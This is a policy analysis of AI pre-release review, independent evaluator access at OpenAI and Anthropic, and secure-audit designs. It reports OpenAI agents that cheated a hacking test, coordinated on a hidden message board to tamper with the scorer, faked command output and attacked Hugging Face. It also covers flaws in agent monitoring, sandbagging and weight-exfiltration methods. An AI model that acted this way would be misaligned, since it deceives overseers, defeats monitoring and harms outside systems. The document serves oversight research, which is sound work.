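The directive was consistent with the order's text, since the clause against licensing applies only to section 3 and section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers alone. But the directive changed what developers could expect if they refused to cooperate. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls makes the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made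 the same argument about GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, but said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

"Licensing" may be too strong a word, since nobody has shown that a company needs approval for every release, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the government now has much more leverage than CAISI's agreements gave it, and companies are assured of neither a clear standard to meet nor a chance to challenge a refusal in court, both of which a licensing law would normally provide.

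### The framework nobody published

On August 3 an official told reporters that the framework was complete, but the White House would not reveal its contents. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies that were not invited still did not know what it contained.

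The people briefed there told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, without clearly defining either condition. This is looser than the cyber threshold in the order. The framework also excludes open models, which is a strange choice from a safety point of view because pre-release testing would, if anything, be more valuable for them. A company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

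On August 7 Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the same order created. It made the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of that month.

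The government answered on October 30. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of records that came with the refusal:

- a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
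- 28 messages to AI companies, from June 25 to September 17, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model

As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether these refusals were lawful.

The messages indicate that officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished and were still doing so in mid-September. The government also said the partners came from confidential customer lists it had received. "Joint selection" may therefore mean that a company proposes its own customers and the government approves them. That would be quick but would favor organizations that already buy from a leading developer.

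### What the secrecy protects

The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relies on protections for shared cybersecurity information, commercial secrets, legal advice and internal deliberations.

Some of the arguments for secrecy are persuasive. If the benchmark were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA. Thieves could use a list of partners to work out where to look for a login to a powerful unreleased model, and the unauthorized access to Mythos in April makes this a realistic concern. Companies might also share fewer details if they expected them to become public.

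These arguments are weaker for the seven-page framework. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) does not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, which it notes are the only things the order classifies. It also quotes an official who said in August that "just because things are unclassified", the White House would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone". Yet in October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the August remark may have been careless, and the court may have to determine which.

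Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a program it hasn't seen, and that companies left out can't find out why. California's legislators were voting on AI standards without knowing the federal ones. Independent evaluators couldn't tell whether the government tests for the kind of behavior that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has produced evidence of such favoritism, but it would be hard to detect under the present arrangement.

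Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Because the rules are both secret and voluntary, a customer hoping to rely on the government's tests can't tell whether a company took part, what officials examined or what they concluded. The government could publish the procedure and the rules for choosing partners while keeping the benchmark and the partners' names secret, which seems unlikely to help an attacker.

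### Outside assessors and published criteria

In her October proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu tries to improve the system while keeping the classified benchmark. Her main worry is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes.

Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers, which work for government sponsors under long-term contracts, as third-party assessors. Her candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The assessor would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal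 program for vetting cloud services. She would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

The centers have an advantage over commercial auditors because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they would assess. They also have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts. This only partly answers the concern, because an existing contract doesn't provide spare staff or the computing power to test a frontier model, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations. An assessment before the 30 days began would also make the developer wait longer, and companies have already shown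 that they strongly dislike waiting. If it took place within the 30 days, the agencies would have less time for their own tests. Running both sets of tests at once would save time, but would give more people access to the model.

Independence is a harder problem. Liu counts the centers' working relationships with the agencies as a strength, and they would help the centers get started quickly. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint and pay the assessors who check the NSA director's judgment. A center might readily report a technical error but hesitate to say that the threshold was in the wrong place. Giving the centers a right to send dissenting findings to the congressional intelligence committees would make the check more credible, with little downside.

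The published criteria are the easier part to support. NIST would have to spend some staff time writing them, and applicants might tailor their applications to the wording, but a small water utility or an open-source security group could find out whether it qualified. The criteria would do less to prevent favoritism as long as the names of the chosen partners stayed secret. Someone outside the White House, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, would have to confidentially check the names against the criteria.

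## Outside investigators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Private evaluators have no official standing, and a company that dislikes their questions can turn them away. But METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has seen more of how AI companies work internally than the published government agreements provide for. It has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models since 2023, mostly by negotiating with one company at a time, and the terms have varied widely.

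### Early reviews of GPT-5 and Claude

In August 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. It wanted to know whether the model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by copying itself and running beyond human control. METR used AI to search the model's written reasoning. The search found many cases of cheating on tests but suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

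A model's reasoning is poor evidence if the developer has trained that reasoning to look harmless, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened. OpenAI therefore answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model's training and METR's access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made the evaluators more confident that their results weren't misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 and modest improvements on it were unlikely to pose either risk.

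OpenAI reviewed the public report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later said the public version left out the checklist's specific language, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. But the checklist was the newest part of the evidence, and without its wording readers couldn't see exactly what OpenAI had promised.

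That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR broadly agreed with the conclusion, but it had to accept many of Anthropic's statements in good faith. It also warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

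Access to both versions also lets outside reviewers judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to redact. Readers who can't see the redacted text can at least learn whether an outsider thought there was a good reason to withhold it.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested their most capable internal models and received non-public information about how the companies used them, access that its *Progress Report* (2026) called unprecedented. METR concluded that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

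### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in, METR called for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. It said independent researchers should ideally run those investigations, or at least review them (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to analyze what had happened (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

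Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and let them talk to staff.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each worked in its own isolated environment and had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag", as proof. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, recounts how one agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on a shared internal file store on July 8. More than 50 others posted within a few hours. Together they quickly worked out how to generate the flags without doing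 the tasks, but they wrongly feared the automatic scorer would fail them for cheating.

About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. People previously believed that only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

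OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, while the outsiders' report was far more revealing. OpenAI could have kept the transcripts to itself, so it deserves some credit for sharing them with the outside investigators.

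The investigators stated the limits of their work. Their agreement with OpenAI confined them to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, almost entirely between July 7 and 13. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after July 13. The agreement excluded both subjects, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

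In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately produced false output, appearing to run one command while running another. The cases the investigators saw were obvious trials of the technique, and the investigators found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original transcripts. But an auditor who relies on logs has to consider that the AI under investigation may have tampered with them.

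With so little time, the team also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken a minor part in the incident. One AI reader described an agent's malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators had no specific evidence that it did so on purpose, but another company's model would have been a safer choice if the terms allowed it.

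OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an internal research prototype, so the investigators couldn't query it. With a copy, they could have run it under different conditions to find out what set off the behavior. But they could not have learned from the weights what happened in July. OpenAI's records contained the messages, the order in which agents joined and the reasons the agents wrote down at the time. Someone with a stolen copy could perhaps have run 1,200 agents on the same test and seen something similar, at great expense, but they wouldn't have learned whether the real incident had gone the same way.

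### Three weeks with the monitoring system

A second project was already under way at OpenAI. From July 21 to August 11, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehavior. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to the company's internal code and documentation, and to the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year.

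Rein and Kaufman found several weaknesses that could have let agents act without effective monitoring. They described them in a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and the public learned of them from a post ten weeks after the exercise ended. This delay is reasonable when a company needs time to fix the weaknesses.

OpenAI responded that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) noted that METR had not evaluated this claim. The exercise covered the system as it stood on July 21 and excluded changes that OpenAI was already making. Outsiders would presumably need another invitation to test whether the repairs work.

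This exercise depended on examining the monitoring system and talking to the people who run it, so access to a model's weights would have been almost useless.

### New terms at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and workspace, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

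Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report, published 16 days apart, show the change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed the older terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic also shared extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

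In the later review, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low but, unlike the company, thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Privately, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

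Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Testing a copy of Claude would not have uncovered this, because the question was how fast Anthropic's research was going. However, the public still can't see much of the evidence behind METR's judgment.

### Who controls the questions and the text

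The terms of four of these projects differ mainly in scope and in how much power the company had over the published text.

| Project | Scope | Non-public material | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Catastrophic risks from one model | The model's reasoning; answers to the checklist | OpenAI reviewed the report before publication |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Agreed with OpenAI: agents' behavior over one week | About 1,300 transcripts; conversations with staff | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
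| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | A section that Anthropic had written | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Review of Anthropic's automated research section, November 2026 | A section that Anthropic had written, within a wider assessment | The private risk report; extensive other data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose this |

The scope of an investigation can matter more than what is redacted from its report. In beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the Hugging Face report, the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note explicitly, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the week they studied, but not about the months of earlier incidents. OpenAI didn't have to redact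 anything about those incidents because nobody was allowed to investigate them.

METR does not accept payment for any of this work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that companies provide access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. The Hugging Face investigation alone used tokens worth about $400,000 at list prices. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably have afforded the tokens, but it could not have bought the transcripts.

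An evaluator with this much access is also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at its expense, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive. Using Anthropic's hardware should reduce this risk if it keeps the company's secrets on its own systems, but it also makes evaluators more dependent on the company they are assessing.

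### Whether goodwill favors friendly evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company embed outside evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the comparison was badly misleading, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't make them leave, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can make them leave.

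Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. It also accepts valuable tokens. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND program to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that there is no proof the money was meant for METR. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at an AI company.

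The point about staffing is hard to dispute, since the Hugging Face team needed AI to get through one week of transcripts. The charge of friendliness fits METR's published work less well. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published its original criticism alongside an updated review that took account of Anthropic's planned changes. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

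But Anthropic could accept these criticisms fairly easily. METR faulted an argument and disputed a threshold, but still rated the risk from the July models as low. It is unclear how either company would treat an evaluator who said that a valuable model was too dangerous to keep running. Readers also can't tell from published reports which evaluators a company declined to invite, or which questions those evaluators would have asked.

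Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views and notice when a company has hired an evaluator who is too friendly to it. She acknowledges that her team didn't publish its AI prompts or code. Redactions also make publication less useful, especially where the evidence is most sensitive.

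She also thinks talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify. METR said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Its recent reviews come closer to an audit, since they test a company's written claims against private evidence and, in one case, against the company's own threshold.

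METR had good reason to accept access on these terms, since nobody else is known to have obtained deeper access. Greenblatt called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent, and without it the public might still believe that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. If METR had refused to take part until companies granted enforceable rights, OpenAI's report would have been the main account. But this is a weak reason for anyone else to treat the arrangement as settled. A company that wanted to answer Gyges could sign a fixed-term contract, let the evaluators choose some of the questions, and agree to explain publicly if it ended their access early.

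## Designs for letting outsiders examine a model without taking a copy

METR's access at OpenAI and Anthropic depended on each company's trust in a handful of people. An auditor the company doesn't know or doesn't like needs an arrangement that requires less trust. Four designs keep the weights under the developer's control: an ordinary interface, an interface with extra permissions, supervised work on the developer's premises, and a secure enclave. An enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment that runs agreed code on secret data and releases only agreed results. How much access a developer needs to give depends on how much auditors miss when they see only outputs.

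### The case against relying on outputs

The best-known argument against relying on black-box access is in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had relied mainly on such access. A language model accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble. Finding no failures is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

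An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which prompt changes will push the model toward a forbidden answer, which is much faster than trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a few examples) to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

Examining a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model treats liberals and conservatives alike. It is much stronger evidence if no detector can identify from the model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, because a model can hardly adapt its answers to views that its activations don't encode.

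They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model through the developer's systems but can't copy the weights. In their comparison of auditing techniques, this allows everything that full white-box access allows except copying. Auditors would therefore lose very little if the weights stayed with the developer, provided somebody could build an interface that flexible. Building one was still an open research problem in 2024.

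*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favorable view of black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit because it carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum may still not be enough to answer some questions.

### Newer tests of the argument

Several later experiments support Casper and colleagues. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (weights) that were trained to secretly serve a particular party. Auditors using five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty unless they knew whom the model served, even if they knew what would trigger it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a white-box method often found substantial bias where a black-box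 method found little.

Permission to alter the model also helps auditors. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some attacks that change a model's weights or activations correlates with the success of held-out prompt-based attacks. An auditor who can tamper with a model may therefore learn something about jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet.

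Other results are less encouraging about examining a model's internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and a second team of auditors tried to identify them. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, mainly because they relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting. Their white-box detectors correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to interpret or trust.

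The most direct challenge comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model using ordinary chat plus one additional tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses at the hidden behavior was right.

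With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box tools that used a second AI to generate varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but one of them lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. On the hardest models, even the best tools lost most of their advantage.

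These figures measure how well one fairly small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used each tool, and a skilled human team might learn more from a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had given it. The best-performing tools also needed more than an ordinary chat window. One forced the model being examined to begin its answer with particular words, and another gave it raw text without the usual chat formatting. A developer can grant these permissions at much less risk than access to the weights.

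These results, together with the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, suggest that auditors should have several kinds of access and that none is reliable enough to use alone. In those experiments, activations from a single layer helped considerably.

### Interfaces and supervised visits

With an ordinary interface, the developer gives the auditor an account, perhaps with higher usage limits than a customer's, and the auditor sends prompts and keeps the answers. This works well for testing how the product behaves for customers, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. The developer reveals little that a customer couldn't see, though a heavy user could distill the model by training another model on its answers.

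The auditor reveals more, because the developer can read the test questions. Even a well-meaning developer might accidentally include them in its training data, which would inflate later scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. The auditor must trust the developer to keep the questions out of training and to serve the real model.

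An interface with extra permissions works in much the same way, except that the developer turns on particular functions for the auditor, such as fine-tuning, switching off safeguards, or reading the activations from chosen layers. The auditor sends a request, and the developer's servers carry it out and return the result. In one version, the auditor writes and debugs the tests on a mock model before the developer runs them on the real one.

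With this design, an auditor can test what the model could do without its safeguards, whether a suppressed ability returns after fine-tuning, and whether the model's activations suggest that it is lying. The design also puts dangerous answers on the auditor's computers. Some readings could let someone reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a specific request and have the dispute adjudicated. The adjudicator would have to be independent, or a developer could reject any awkward request on security grounds. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer's servers had run the request on the right model.

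Auditors can work under supervision at the company's offices. The company screens them, gives them a locked-down computer on which they can run their own tools, and checks whatever they want to take away. This has precedent in more dangerous industries. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

A visit is the best choice for open-ended work, such as a search for a hidden objective, because the auditors can change their approach as they learn more. If the agreement allows it, they can also talk to staff and read logs, which they couldn't do through an interface to the model. But they may remember a valuable training method even if they take no files. The developer has to trust the visitors, the visitors have to trust that they are seeing the real model and complete records, and everyone else has to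 trust a report that few people could check.

### How a secure enclave works

Someone who rents a computer normally has to trust its owner not to look at the data and to run the program as requested. An enclave reduces the need for this trust by using secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip signs messages with these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

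When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also computes and signs a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The signed hash is called an attestation. The parties check that the fingerprint matches the one they expect before sending any secrets. Ideally the source code is public and anyone can rebuild it to get the same fingerprint, because otherwise the parties would know only that the enclave was running some fixed program.

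An audit in which neither side sees the other's secrets then has seven steps, as Trask and colleagues describe it:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor prepares the test questions and scoring code.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This side can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both sides check the attestation.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test.
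5. Both upload their secret material and code. Either can black out sensitive parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Software confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test, gives the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it, and shuts down.

An enclave is a good way to find out how a model scores on a secret test. In principle, an auditor could also run detectors on the model's activations and take away only the scores. But exploratory work is awkward because both sides must approve the code first, and an enclave reveals nothing about how the company's staff behave.

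Both parties need to trust the chip manufacturer and believe it won't collude with the cloud provider. The auditor also has to trust the developer to upload the right weights, because the attestation shows which software ran but doesn't by itself show that customers get the same model. A developer could publish a fingerprint of the deployed weights for the enclave to check, but someone would still have to confirm that the public service uses those weights.

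### Two enclave trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AISI. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the AISI's secret questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files and compute the result.

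The trial showed that two organizations could work through the procedure, but neither put a real secret at risk. The model's architecture was also fully visible to the outside researcher. The team did not settle how to run the system across many chips, where the timing of messages between chips might leak information.

Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial on August 27, 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model. The trial ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud.

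Two outside groups separately tested Google DeepMind's model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing, used unreleased prompts about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, which came from the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body, used its own secret prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

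The technical report describes several shortfalls. Gemini used some proprietary code that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or check it against the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the system and get the same fingerprint, because the build process needed private signing keys. The parties also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

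The last problem is serious because Google also developed the model being examined and owned the computers. An enclave is supposed to remove the need to trust the cloud provider, but the evaluators still had to place considerable trust in Google. The next trial would be more convincing with a different cloud provider and an independent attestation service.

The trial is nonetheless an advance. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* could cite only tests on a small model and said the technique needed significant efficiency gains to be viable for frontier systems. Encryption now seems to add little computing, which Trask and colleagues estimate at under 5%. They say the main bottleneck is legal work and code review. The largest models need many chips working together, which neither trial attempted. The report on the Gemini trial doesn't give the model's scores, so it provides evidence about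 the method but almost none about whether Gemini was safe. NIST has arranged to work with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind to inform voluntary standards.

### Limiting how much can leave

All four designs have to let some information out, and a thief could try to steal the model by the same route. Limiting how much information gets out makes this much harder.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, and a thief controls the machine that holds them. Copying the weights over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the developer lets only one gigabyte a day leave the machine, copying them takes 1,000 days. By then the model would probably be obsolete, and the developer would have had almost three years to notice the theft.

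This limit would hardly restrict an auditor who reads text, because a gigabyte holds well over 100 million words. Activations take up much more space. If a layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers for every token, a gigabyte holds that layer's activations for only about 62,000 tokens. The auditor would do better to run detectors on the developer's side and take out only the scores. The limit also has to apply to all accounts combined, since ten accounts with a gigabyte each would reduce the 1,000 days to 100.

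A developer can strictly limit data transfer on a machine set aside for audits, but not on the servers that answer customers, which may send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a thief who has taken over such a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies.

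Their defense relies on a model's random choices being reproducible. A model picks each token partly by chance, using a number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can recompute nearly all the choices. In their experiments, only about 2% of tokens remained uncertain, because of tiny rounding differences. The developer would log each prompt, reply and seed. A separate server would then recompute a random sample and flag tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced.

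This limits how much a thief can hide. If the checker would accept *A* tokens at some position, a thief can hide at most log₂ *A* bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. A thief who could freely choose from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could hide 17 bits at each position. Adding up the limits for all positions gives the most that could leak without detection.

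Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this would cut feasible leakage at least a hundredfold. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, they measured a reduction of more than 200 times. For a one-terabyte model on a server sending about a terabyte a day, the time needed to steal it would rise from about one day to over 200. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The thief has no other way out, such as a stolen drive, an employee's laptop or signals hidden in the timing of replies.
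- The checking server is honest and secure.
- Nobody can alter the logs without detection.
- The thief can't predict or influence which replies the server will check.
- Every reply that leaves matches a logged prompt.

The second assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a thief who can take over one of the company's servers might be able to take over another. The researchers suggest isolating the checking server, almost completely if necessary. They acknowledge that the method detects theft but doesn't prevent it, and that it can't be the only safeguard. A thief who doesn't mind getting caught could steal faster, and one who searched for unusual prompts might find some that leave more tokens uncertain.

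The same recomputation also tests whether a reply came from a particular model, and a related method could tell a model from a compressed version of itself within 300 tokens. A trusted third party that ran the checking server could therefore catch a developer substituting another model's answers. The third party would need to be sure that the server held the right weights, and an enclave might help with that.

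### The RUSI framework

These technical designs leave open who should get which kind of access and what each side must do to keep it safe. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, set up a taskforce on these questions with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. Its framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers who study closed models, but not government regulators.

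It uses three access levels, which the RUSI authors took from Charnock and colleagues:

| Level | What the evaluator can use | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Final answers and basic documentation | Basic outside checks and finding vulnerabilities |
| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, raw reasoning, some activations, fine-tuning, and fuller documents on training and safety | Drawing out abilities and finding more vulnerabilities |
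| AL3, white-box | Weights, all activations, training data and internal findings | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

The framework then rates the risks of each type of access. Asking the model questions carries a medium risk of theft through distillation, while reading its internals carries a high risk of theft. Permission to change the internals is the most dangerous overall, because someone could remove safeguards or insert a hidden backdoor. Access to training data carries a high risk that a rival could reproduce the model's abilities. These ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

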